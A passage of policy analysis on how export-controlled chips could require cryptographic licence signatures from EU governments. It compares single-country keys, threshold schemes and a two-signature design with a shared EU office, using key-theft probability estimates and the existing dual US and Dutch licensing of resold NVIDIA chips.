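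The company would also have trouble holding anyone responsible. It could challenge BAFA's refusal in a German court, but that court cannot order ten other governments to sign. If Germany revoked the licence, the other governments could keep signing new licences for the chip unless Germany's signature was compulsory.

Letting any one country's signature unlock a chip would respect national control but would be very insecure. If each of 27 keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, there would be a 75% chance of at least one theft, and the chip would accept the stolen key even if that country had no authority over the exporter. If each country split its key among three offices under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance would fall to 18%.

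A better fit would be two signatures, one from the responsible country and one from a shared EU office. The office would confirm that the right country had signed and that any country with a binding objection had been able to raise it. It would have no power to judge the customer. A thief would need both a national key and the office's key, which would reduce the annual risk to 3.7%, or 0.9% if the countries also split their own keys. The EU would have to pass a law to create the office, and a failure there could stop licensing in all 27 countries at once.

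Some exports already need approval from two governments. American controls can still apply to a chip after its first sale, so a Dutch company that wants to resell NVIDIA chips outside the EU may need a licence from BIS. If the chips are also on the EU's control list, it may need another from the Dutch authorities. Either government can refuse, but only under its own law, and the company knows which one to appeal to. A chip that required a separate signature from each government would match this arrangement closely. A joint threshold signature would enforce the same 2-of-2 rule, but if the licence never arrived, the owner could not tell from the chip which government had withheld its part.
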